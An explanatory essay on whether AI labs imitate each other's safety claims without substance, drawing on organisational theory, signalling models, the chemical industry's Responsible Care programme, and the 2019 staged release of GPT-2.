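# Do AI labs copy each other's safety claims without the substance?

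## How to tell copied words from copied safety measures

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, sometimes keep a finished model from the public or let only selected customers use it, and give safety as the reason. Rival labs have often said or done something similar within weeks or months.

In a recent example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small number of companies. In April 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of its competitor OpenAI, criticised that release as fear-based marketing. At the time, OpenAI was opening GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model tuned for defensive security work, to thousands of developers, as Neowin reported in *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense*. On 7 May, however, OpenAI announced GPT-5.5-Cyber and offered it only as a limited preview to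 vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

OpenAI seems to have taken up the practice that its chief executive had mocked, though its restriction was narrower than Anthropic's. In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, OpenAI pointed out that it had released GPT-5.5 itself two weeks earlier. It now reserved a version with fewer guardrails for vetted users, whereas Anthropic had kept its whole model from general release.

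To judge whether OpenAI copied Anthropic, and if so what it copied, we need to distinguish safety framing from substance. A lab uses *safety framing* when it gives safety as the reason for a decision about a model. The *substance* is whatever the lab does differently because of its safety claim, such as delaying a release, restricting access, adding safeguards or allowing outside checks. A rival can copy the framing with or without the substance. It can also arrive at the same measure independently.

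### Why firms imitate each other

*The iron cage revisited*, a widely used 1983 paper by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, describes three processes that make organisations in the same field more alike. In the coercive process, a government or another powerful body pressures them to take the same form. In the normative process, professionals with the same training bring the same practices wherever they work. In the mimetic process, an organisation that does not know what works imitates another.

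A company can copy another for quite different reasons. Lieberman and Asaba (2006), in *Why do firms imitate each other?*, sorted theories of business imitation into two groups. In information-based imitation, a firm follows another because it thinks the other knows something. In rivalry-based imitation, a firm follows to keep level with a competitor or to soften the competition between them. A lab that holds back a model because a rival with better tests has held back a comparable one is imitating for information. A lab that adopts a policy on dangerous models because it fears losing a bank's business to a rival that already has one is imitating out of rivalry, and it need not believe in the danger.

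Asaba and Lieberman had earlier tried to separate these motives in *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?* (1999), using data on 48 Japanese soft-drink makers from 1985 to 1991. They wanted to explain why firms launched similar products at around the same time. For example, Nisshin Seiyu, an edible-oil producer, launched a honey drink in 1985, Suntory followed in 1986, and twenty-eight firms introduced one in 1989. Firms that copy for information should follow the largest companies, whose moves are the best guide to demand, while firms that copy out of rivalry should follow companies like themselves.

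Asaba and Lieberman found that when firms decided whether to enter a brand-new product category, they followed the five largest makers, and the moves of similar firms made no measurable difference. In established categories, the largest makers had no special influence, and firms followed others from the same original industry. A dairy company, for example, would follow other dairy companies. Firms also appeared to follow others of similar size, but that effect was not statistically significant.

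Applied to AI, this suggests that a new kind of safety measure, whose value nobody yet knows, should spread from the lab that others think is best informed, while a familiar kind should spread among labs that sell similar models to the same customers. The theories are less helpful on timing, but they do have implications. A lab that copies for information has reason to wait until it has learned something from the leader's move. Each additional lab that moves adds to the evidence, and late followers may stop consulting their own tests, which economists call an information cascade. A lab that copies out of rivalry falls further behind each week it waits, so it should respond quickly, perhaps before it has finished its own tests.

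This is awkward to apply to AI labs. Japan had dozens of drink makers, large and small, whereas only a handful of labs work at the frontier of AI, and the best informed of them are also one another's closest rivals. When OpenAI follows Anthropic, it follows a firm that is both well informed and a close rival, so knowing who copied whom will rarely reveal the motive.

Competition does not always make firms alike. *Competition or Imitation?*, by Barnett, Xiao and Zhou, contrasts the sociologists' account with ecological theory, in which competition makes organisations differ. The ecological account fits OpenAI's decision in April 2026 well, when it widened access just after Anthropic had narrowed it. OpenAI's decision in May looks more like imitation.

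### When two labs have the same reason

Labs may also act alike without copying, because they reach the same capability or face the same law at the same time. Asaba and Lieberman had a similar concern in their study of drink launches. They counted other firms' launches over the previous six months, because marketing staff had told them that copying a drink took up to that long. But a firm that launched within six months might have had the idea independently, and a real imitator might have needed longer. They concluded only that firms adopt similar products, not that they imitate each other.

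The May 2026 case has this problem. Axios reported on tests suggesting that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software bugs. If Anthropic had a good reason to restrict Mythos Preview, OpenAI had much the same reason to restrict GPT-5.5.

A government can also cause labs to act alike. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI later launched GPT-5.6 to only about 20 organisations because the US government asked it to. On the day OpenAI announced that model, the government allowed Anthropic to offer Claude Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, two weeks after forcing Anthropic to suspend it. Someone who saw only the two short customer lists might have concluded that one lab was copying the other, but DiMaggio and Powell would have attributed the similarity to coercion.

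Similar behaviour is therefore weak evidence that one lab copied another. The timing of a measure can help show whether a lab was copying a rival or responding to its own model's capabilities. If capability is the cause, a lab should act when its own model crosses the dangerous level, whatever its rivals have announced, and do nothing while its models are far below that level. Capability is a much less plausible explanation when a lab restricts a weak model the week after a famous announcement. Both explanations can also be true, since a lab may have been preparing a measure and hurried it out because a rival got there first.

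### Policies on paper

Even where a lab clearly copied a rival's policy, it may not have copied what the rival does. Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave the classic account of this gap in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations take on many offices, programmes and procedures because the public, the courts or the state expect them to, whether or not these help with the work. The expectations then conflict with the work, and organisations cope by letting what they do differ from what their policies say. Meyer and Rowan called this gap between announced policy and practice *decoupling*. They wrote that hospitals, for example, treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates. One consequence, important for AI, is that organisations in the same industry can have similar formal structures and still differ widely in practice.

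Meyer and Rowan also argued that copying without substance is most likely where an organisation's output is hard to appraise. Customers can inspect a car, so a carmaker has to make the car work. A school's output is harder to judge, so the school depends on people's confidence in it. Inspection threatens that confidence because it implies that somebody may not be acting in good faith. Such organisations therefore keep inspection rare or ceremonial, and outsiders often go along with them. AI safety is more like the school than the car, because a customer can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes good code but can't tell how thoroughly the lab tested whether it could help someone make biological weapons.

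Bromley and Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) distinguishes two forms of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation has a policy but does not carry it out, as when a lab promises to test every new model for dangerous abilities and then skips the tests. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation carries out its policy, but the policy does little for the goal. This happens if a lab runs every test it promised, but the tests would miss a dangerous ability. Bromley and Powell thought means–ends decoupling was the more common and more consequential form, because modern demands for accountability push organisations to do what they have announced. They thought it led to increasingly complex internal structures, perpetual reform and resources diverted from the core goal.

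*Safety-washing* means using safety claims to look more careful than one is. The word follows *greenwashing*, which does the same with environmental claims and has been measured in the chemical industry. Writers on AI have more often spoken of ethics washing. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) describe it as promoting an image of responsible action for the sake of reputation. They add that no practice is washing in itself. High-level principles are well suited to washing because they are easy to write, but whether they count as washing depends on whether anyone turns them into regular practice. Reputation may not be the only benefit. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti, whom Abiri (2024) quotes in *Public Constitutional AI*, described ethics language as a façade that can serve to justify deregulation.

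A sincere policy that fails leaves the same gap between words and practice as an insincere one. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressures developed this gap in different ways and for different reasons. Some created it deliberately, while in others it emerged without anyone choosing it. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) describes how the gap can emerge unintentionally in a company that develops AI. Engineers see their job as the quality of one product, managers see theirs as revenue, and the ethicists hired to consider the wider questions may have no real say, so nobody takes responsibility for those questions. Schiff and colleagues think a firm's motives are usually a mixture of ethical concern, economic logic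 and signalling.

More recent evidence is also consistent with muddle. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies of responsible AI practitioners. It found that awareness had grown and firms had adopted more guidelines and tools, but practitioners often still lacked the training and organisational support to do the work.

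An outsider can usually see only that a lab has published a policy but does not practice it. The accurate word for this is decoupling. Calling it safety-washing requires evidence of intent, such as internal messages or the lab continuing to advertise the policy after learning that its staff do not follow it.

### What a careless lab will pay to look careful

A careless lab can make the same safety claims as a careful one, and it has a special reason to, because copying could help it pass for careful. Asaba and Lieberman summarise a theory by the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, in which people in the market cannot tell good managers from bad ones but know that the good ones have the same information. The bad managers therefore ignore what they know and copy the others to pass for good.

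A *costly signal* is an act that shows intent because someone without that intent would lose too much by doing it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, has applied the idea to AI labs.

Suppose a careful lab and a careless lab each have a finished model, and either would gain $10 million in contracts if customers believed it was careful. Each week of delay costs the careless lab $2 million in lost sales. It costs the careful lab only $1 million on balance, because that lab uses the time to find and repair faults that would have caused later losses. A lab that releases at once looks careless and gains nothing. If customers take a delay of *t* weeks as proof of care, a careful lab that waits that long gains 10 − *t* million dollars, and a careless one gains 10 − 2*t* million.

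| What the lab does | Careful lab's gain | Careless lab's gain | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a statement, no delay | 10 | 10 | Both |
| Delays 3 weeks | 7 | 4 | Both |
| Delays 5 weeks | 5 | 0 | Careful lab; the careless lab is indifferent |
| Delays 7 weeks | 3 | −4 | Careful lab only |
| Delays 12 weeks | −2 | −14 | Neither |

The careless lab stops copying at five weeks, when the delay costs it the full 10 units it hoped to gain. A delay of between five and ten weeks therefore lets customers tell the two labs apart. If the delay is shorter than five weeks, both labs adopt it, so customers learn nothing from it and will stop paying 10 units for it.

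This result is sensitive to the numbers. If the careful lab also lost 2 units a week, both labs would give up at the same point, and no delay of any length would separate them. A delay therefore separates the labs only if it hurts the careless lab more. If the careless lab's model is not finished, it loses nothing by waiting and can match any delay. A lab also has to give up more to prove that it is careful when a reputation for safety is worth more. For example, if the reward for looking careful doubles to 20, the careless lab will copy delays of up to ten weeks.

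Outside checks can deter lying even when a lab offers only a bare statement. Suppose a careless lab gains 10 units by lying but loses 30 if exposed, and outsiders catch a false statement with probability *q*. Its expected gain from lying is then 10 − 30*q*, which is negative when *q* exceeds one third.

### When imitation is the aim

Anthropic has said it hopes for a *race to the top*, in which rivals copy good safety practice because it is good for business. On that view, a copied safety measure is a success, so complaints about copying are misplaced.

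A costly signal works only while the careless lab doesn't copy it, whereas a race to the top works when the careless lab does. If the reward is 20 and the delay is seven weeks, the careful lab gains 13 and the careless lab gains 6, so both wait. Customers can no longer tell the two apart, but the public gets two delayed models instead of one. Whether anybody is safer depends on what the careless lab does with its seven weeks. If it does nothing with the model in that time, it has copied the delay without making the model safer.

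The danger for the race is a rival that copies only the words. Such a lab gets part of the reward without carrying out the safety measure, and it makes customers sceptical, which reduces the careful lab's reward for carrying it out. A survey and interviews by Smith and colleagues suggest which measures are easy to copy. The product managers they studied could carry out low-effort safeguards, such as a review within their own team, without encouragement from above, but audits and delayed shipments needed incentives from the organisation.

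### Five checks

Five questions help to sort the cases. Two are about whether a lab copied, namely who made the claim first and how similar the wording is. The other three are about whether the claim had substance, namely what the lab gave up to carry out the measure, whether anyone verified it, and how long it lasted. A lab can copy a measure and carry it out faithfully, or invent an empty one itself, so evidence of copying doesn't settle whether a measure has substance.

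One test is whether the follower was working on its measure before the leader's announcement. A draft, contract or test result dated before the announcement is good evidence against simple copying. A later start is weaker evidence for copying, because the follower may not have needed the measure until its own model became dangerous. The order can be hard to establish, because labs choose when to announce what they have been preparing and hold most of the relevant documents.

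One sign of copying is that the follower reuses the leader's reasons and terms. Two labs writing policies independently are unlikely to choose the same unusual phrases or numbered levels of danger, though they may share the ordinary vocabulary of their field or of a law that binds them both. Matching wording doesn't show that the labs' practices match, as Meyer and Rowan's lookalike organisations illustrate, and a lab that has copied a measure in earnest may give it a new name.

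One sign that a lab has copied more than the words is that it gave up sales, time, users, or control over what outsiders may publish when a careless lab would have refused. Outsiders can seldom measure these sacrifices well. A delay that a lab describes as caution may come from an unfinished product or a shortage of computing power. A lab can also sacrifice a lot for a measure that does nothing for safety.

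The *verification* test is whether outsiders could check the claim. Independent testers with real access can establish that a lab did what it promised, but they will have more trouble establishing that the promise was worth making, which is the gap Bromley and Powell described. An inspection can also be ceremonial if the lab decides what the inspectors see. But secrecy does not show bad faith, because publishing details about a dangerous capability can be dangerous.

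The final check is *duration*, or whether the measure lasted under competition. The most telling test is when a rival releases something comparable without the safeguard and the lab starts to lose customers by keeping it. If the lab drops the safeguard then, the most likely explanation is that it could sustain the measure only while it had no competitors. But labs also have good reasons to end a measure, such as when the risk turns out smaller than they feared or a better safeguard becomes available. This check also takes time, so it can settle little about a measure that is only a few weeks old.

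### The episodes nobody remembers

All five checks start from an episode that somebody noticed, and people notice these episodes because another lab followed. Nobody reports imitation when a lab holds back a model and no rival reacts, or when a lab lengthens its testing after a rival's announcement without telling anyone. The well-known cases therefore overrepresent public imitation.

Asaba and Lieberman avoided much of this problem because their data on new products included every month in which a firm launched nothing. They had 40,896 observations, each for one firm, one product and one month. A comparable record for AI would have to list every release at which a lab could have held back but did not, and every restriction that its rivals ignored. A few famous episodes can show how imitation works and whether the copied measures had any substance, but not how often labs imitate each other.

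## What happened when chemical companies adopted a shared safety programme

There is much more evidence about the US chemical industry than about AI labs. In 1989 its main trade association committed every member to the same safety programme, Responsible Care, but most chemical firms were not members. Federal law already required all plants above a certain size to report their toxic emissions, so researchers could check whether members polluted less than non-members.

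### A promise without penalties

The industry created Responsible Care because it was losing the public's trust. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. People did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so accidents at careless firms also hurt careful ones. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of several trade associations and found such codes only in industries that citizens and government saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

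The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices on matters such as emergency response, plant safety and pollution. The codes specified procedures but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount. King and Lenox noted that a firm could meet that requirement by using less office paper.

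The programme did not require outside checks. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never expelled one. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The board consisted of executives from the member firms, and antitrust rules often limit how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a collective agreement.

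The members of Responsible Care adopted identical wording together, so there is no question of who copied whom. The open questions are whether the promise placed any burden on them and whether they kept it.

### Dirtier firms joined and improved no faster

King and Lenox tested two theories. Optimists thought that a programme without penalties could still work through the pressures that DiMaggio and Powell had described. Chief executives would shame laggards at meetings, new values would take hold, and firms would learn better methods from each other. Pessimists expected dirty firms to join to shield themselves from criticism, then make less effort once the pressure on them eased. After an accident, a firm could even cite its membership as evidence that it had not been negligent.

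The data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of emissions that factories report each year. The study covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the programme began. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because the inventory includes both chlorine gas and food colouring and total pounds would have been misleading. One pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees, separately for each branch of the industry and each year. A plant's score was the difference between its actual and predicted emissions, and a firm's score was the average for its plants, weighted by their size.

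The firms that belonged to the programme in 1990 were larger and better known than non-members. They were also dirtier than their size and branch predicted, and they were concentrated in the dirtier branches. Over the following years their scores improved more slowly than those of non-members. This difference was statistically significant in the main models, but not when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, a method that relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were more confident in concluding that members had not improved faster than in concluding that membership had made firms worse.

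After Responsible Care began, the annual rate at which non-members cut their weighted emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by less than two. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have had its greatest effect on firms that never joined, by drawing public attention to them.

The members' poor showing may have innocent explanations. The members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier. Pollution also varies a lot from year to year because of things like accidents and new equipment, and the models accounted for only a small part of that variation.

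A more serious difficulty is that firms chose whether to join. If firms joined because they found pollution hard to cut, their slow progress would be a cause of their membership rather than a result of it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove this bias by looking for influences on a firm's decision to join that had no direct effect on the plant they were measuring. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution at its Louisiana plant. If the Louisiana plant's emissions fall anyway, the programme is a plausible cause.

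Their working paper covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In the raw figures, the toxicity of members' air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year in the 1990s, against 2.6% for non-members. But when Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared similar plants and corrected for the decision to join, they found that membership brought no reduction on average, and in several versions of the analysis it raised this measure by 7–9%. Their final estimate, from a somewhat larger sample, was that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, about as much as the average plant cut in four years.

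The size of the increase depends on the method. Neither research team found any benefit to the environment, even though members could truthfully have advertised large cuts.

### Fewer accidents, where safety paid

The programme seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar database of 2,963 plants and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave an estimated reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

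The larger figure should be treated with some caution. In the raw data, members had more accidents than non-members (1.59 against 1.12 per 100 plants a year), and the benefit appears only after correcting for the kind of firm that joined. Even with that correction, the result was significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. The two methods did give results in the same direction, though.

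Financial incentives may explain why firms kept a promise about accidents but neglected one about pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides on the same research, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that preventing accidents was cheap and profitable. It lowered a firm's insurance and liability costs, and much of it required only the attention of senior managers. The programme encouraged that attention by making them sign annual reports and answer to other chief executives at regional meetings. Cutting pollution, by contrast, meant buying equipment or redesigning a production process. Several of the pollutants were unregulated, so a firm might earn nothing by reducing them.

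Other countries and industries copied Responsible Care long before there was evidence that it reduced accidents. In a case study, Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop count versions of the programme in 45 countries by 2000 and note that other industries, including electricity, had based programmes on it. After the BP oil spill of 2010, a US national commission recommended that oil and gas drillers set up a similar scheme. According to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, no study had shown by then that Responsible Care or any similar programme reduced accidents.

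### Outside certification made little difference

King and Lenox had suggested that self-regulation might need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", and the industry moved some way towards this. When the Duke Chronicle covered their research in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that according to a federal report, his work with Lenox had directly helped the programme achieve its promise.

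From 2005 the association required members to be certified by independent auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 member and non-member plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found that certification had no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

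The most likely reason is that the auditors checked management systems rather than emissions. As Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explained in an early draft of the emissions study, a company had to show that it had a system for setting environmental goals and assessing its progress, but the standard did not set any level of emissions. A firm could pass honestly and go on polluting as before, which is a clear case of means–ends decoupling. Government rules also came to cover more of the programme's original activities, rising from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002, which left less for a voluntary scheme to add.

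Responsible Care has nonetheless lasted for more than 35 years. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), from the same association under its present name, reports third-party audits at nearly 1,200 facilities and a 6% reduction in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Without figures for comparable non-members, nobody can tell how much of that reduction the programme caused. The programme's survival is also weak evidence of substance, because companies can easily stay in a programme that demands little of them.

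Even accurate emissions figures can mislead if they cover only one firm. Duchin, Gao and Xu, in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, studied companies that sold polluting plants after an environmental incident. Pollution did not decline after the sales. The buyers faced weaker environmental pressure and often had supply or joint-venture links with the sellers. The sellers then promoted their green policies to investors and gained better environmental and social ratings and lower compliance costs.

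### Investors rewarded the announcement

Researchers can measure the rewards for an empty promise more exactly in the stock market. In the 1980s shareholders complained that chief executives were paid well even when their companies did badly. Many companies responded with long-term incentive plans, which pay executives for meeting profit targets over three to six years. *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) examined 197 plans that large US companies adopted between 1985 and 1991. Companies never made an award under 102 of them.

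They then calculated how much each company's shares outperformed those of companies with similar market risk around the date the company told its shareholders about the plan.

| Period around the announcement | Average extra return, plan used | Average extra return, plan never used |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1.85% | 2.13% |
| 11 days | 2.12% | 1.79% |
| 31 days | 0.86% | 1.15% |
| About a year | 1.59% | 1.96% |

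Investors rewarded companies about as well for plans they didn't use as for plans they did, and the gain was still there a year later. Investors could have told the two apart, because every company that used its plan announced the first awards in the same document as the plan.

The wording mattered too. Some companies explained that the plan would align executives' interests with those of shareholders. When a plan went unused, shareholders earned 2.83% over two days if the company had given this explanation and 1.37% if it had not. Companies with unused plans were also less likely in later years to appoint a separate board chair or increase the share of outside directors. Both reforms would have given the board more control over the chief executive, and the unused plan seems to have reduced the pressure to adopt them.

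Share buybacks followed a similar pattern. A buyback plan allows a company to return cash to shareholders by purchasing its own stock, but doesn't oblige it to buy any. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, counted 544 new plans at 412 companies between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years. In an average year, companies with a plan bought only about 9% of the shares available under it. They bought less when the chief executive dominated the board, and when they shared directors with companies that had not carried out their own buyback plans, or even their executive pay plans. Companies appear to have learned from each other that they could announce a policy and not carry it out.

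According to Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008), Zajac and Westphal found that investors' reaction to buyback announcements turned from negative to positive in the mid-1980s, as beliefs about good corporate practice changed. *Pluralistic ignorance*, a survey of securities analysts, found evidence that analysts stayed positive about buyback plans despite private reservations because they underestimated how many of their colleagues shared them. Analysts who talked to each other often were less prone to this mistake.

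When a company makes a promise can be a clue to whether the promise is empty. Westphal and Zajac's earlier study of CEO pay, *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994), found that early adopters of these plans were more likely to be serious about tying pay to shareholders' interests, while later ones may have been seeking legitimacy, because by then respectable companies were expected to have a plan.

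### What carries over to AI labs

AI labs also share a reputation, since a disaster at one would probably damage public trust in all of them. King and Lenox explained why a shared reputation is a weaker motive for care than it sounds. Fishermen who overfish lose their own catch, but polluting firms suffer only if the public thinks badly of them, so a trade association can help its members by improving the industry's image without reducing its pollution. Labs that sign a joint safety pledge could likewise improve their image without becoming safer.

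The findings on accidents suggest that a lab is most likely to keep promises about risks that would harm the lab itself. It has strong reasons to prevent the theft of a model or to stop the model deleting a customer's files, because it would bear much of the loss. If the model helped a stranger make a weapon, most of the harm would fall on other people. Promises about that kind of risk therefore need more outside checking, of results as well as procedures.

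Results are much harder to check in AI. Researchers studying chemical companies could count the pounds of arsenic that the law required plants to report, but there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is. Outsiders have rated the labs' safety frameworks, which are their published policies on dangerous capabilities, but these frameworks, like the Responsible Care codes, describe what a company says it will do rather than measure its results. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

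The studies of chemical companies could compare members with well over a thousand non-members. There are only a handful of frontier AI labs, too few for any statistical method to separate the effect of a safety policy from the character of the labs that adopt it. The evidence on late adopters gives a reason to look harder at a lab that follows others, but it comes from large samples of companies and can't show that any particular follower is insincere.

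Self-regulation could be easier in an industry with few companies, however, because one or two may value the industry's reputation enough to do more than their share to protect it. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that the political scientist Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents in US nuclear plants. The institute dealt with even fewer companies, and regulation limited the competition between them. It also had the support of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Frontier AI has as few companies as nuclear power did, but they compete much harder, and a lab that slows down for safety can lose customers to one that does not.

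## GPT-2 and the withheld text, image and voice generators that followed, 2019 to 2024

In 2019 an AI lab had much less to lose by slowing down, because hardly anyone was selling text generators. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then known as a nonprofit research group, announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, GPT-2 could continue coherently for a page, although it often needed a few tries and sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water. AI researchers at the time usually published their trained models, but OpenAI published only a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

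### What OpenAI said, and what it released when

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributed the decision to withhold GPT-2 to "concerns about malicious applications", namely fake news, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected other researchers to reproduce the model, but thought withholding it would limit how many could do so at first and give the field some time to discuss the consequences.

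The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from the press and does not appear in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, although people now remember it as OpenAI's own. The Independent attributed the claim to GPT-2's creators the next day in the headline of Cockburn (2019), *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*. Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* still attributed it to OpenAI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called a headline of this kind overwrought.

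OpenAI tried to correct the record. According to The Next Web, it said that it did not know whether GPT-2 was dangerous and that it was worried about text generators in general. Before the announcement, though, OpenAI had sent selected journalists an email that was half about the new model and half about the ethics of releasing models, and The Next Web thought this mixture had done much to produce the confusing headlines.

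In February 2019, OpenAI gave no timetable for releasing the rest of GPT-2 and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted what it called *staged release*, publishing the model in steps from smaller to larger versions. A model's size is measured in parameters, the numbers it adjusts during training.

| 2019 | Largest public version | Share of full size | Outside access to larger versions |
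|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | None announced |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Selected partners in AI and security |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Four research institutions |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | No larger version existed |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, says the lab adopted staged release instead of publishing everything in February. That makes the release sound more planned than it was, because OpenAI first refused to release the model and worked out a schedule later. MIT Technology Review described the May decision as a change of position, and the February announcement supports that reading.

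### What OpenAI learned about misuse

During those nine months OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. Solaiman and colleagues reported finding people there who discussed misusing GPT-2, but no direct misuse. These people showed little technical understanding, and their discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought media attention had prompted it, so OpenAI's announcement may have created some of the interest the company then monitored. They could not rule out misuse by skilled criminals or states, which are much harder to observe, and they knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

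OpenAI's partners tested how GPT-2 could be misused. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned copies of the model on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and the copies produced propaganda for each ideology. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, the half-size version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. The small gain from the last doubling in size made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model.

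Detection was less encouraging. OpenAI released the full model with its own detector, which recognised the model's text about 95% of the time. But in August it had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate, because even a small share of false alarms would be a nuisance on a large platform.

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This could mean that the delay had worked or that GPT-2 had never been very dangerous, and OpenAI had no comparison to show which. By then it also thought secrecy was no longer useful, since determined people could build the model themselves.

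### Publicity stunt or rehearsal

Many researchers thought OpenAI was seeking attention, and Packt Hub collected some of their tweets. Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear, obstructing reproducible science, and presenting the work as if nobody had done anything like it before. Mark Riedl called the decision to withhold the model a "win-win-win" for the lab. He said it had done good work, made the work look more impressive by withholding it, and got to talk about saving the world. Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen the results early while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model.

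The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton made the more substantial criticism in an essay that also appears on Zeus News. He thought GPT-2 was good but ordinary research, of a kind that any of tens of labs might produce within a month or two. If so, keeping one copy private would achieve nothing. But he also thought it plausible that OpenAI's staff were sincerely worried. The charge that withholding the model was futile is separate from the charge that OpenAI wanted publicity, and it could be true even of a completely honest lab.

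OpenAI's defenders mostly conceded that others would soon have the model. In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to an open letter in the same magazine, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, the Stanford student Eric Zelikman expected a public copy within months. He argued that the field should practise on a model whose release had real but limited consequences before anyone built one where a mistake would be serious. The law professor Ryan Calo had a more immediate worry. In an interview reproduced in Stanford CIS's *This AI is so good at writing*, he explained that fake text combined with computer-generated faces could make convincing bots. Calo had some connection to OpenAI, which had thanked him for comments on its draft announcement.

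Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, tried to work out what delaying GPT-2's release would achieve. OpenAI had trained GPT-2's predecessor on eight graphics processors for a month. The new model was about ten times larger, so a copy would need around eighty processors for a month, or ten rented servers at $7.34 an hour each. That comes to about $50,000, which Howard doubled to allow for trial and error. A foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily afford $100,000, but most of the people trying to detect its propaganda could not. Howard did not know whether the benefit of giving everyone at least a couple of months' warning outweighed the harm of leaving defenders less well equipped than attackers.

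Howard's estimate of the cost was about right. In August 2019, shortly after OpenAI released the half-size model, two master's students at Brown University published a full-size replica. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. The students had never worked on language models. They adapted the published code of another text generator, Grover, and their model scored close to GPT-2 on most tests. They argued that withholding the model no longer protected anyone because so many people could repeat their work, while a public model would help researchers detect fake text.

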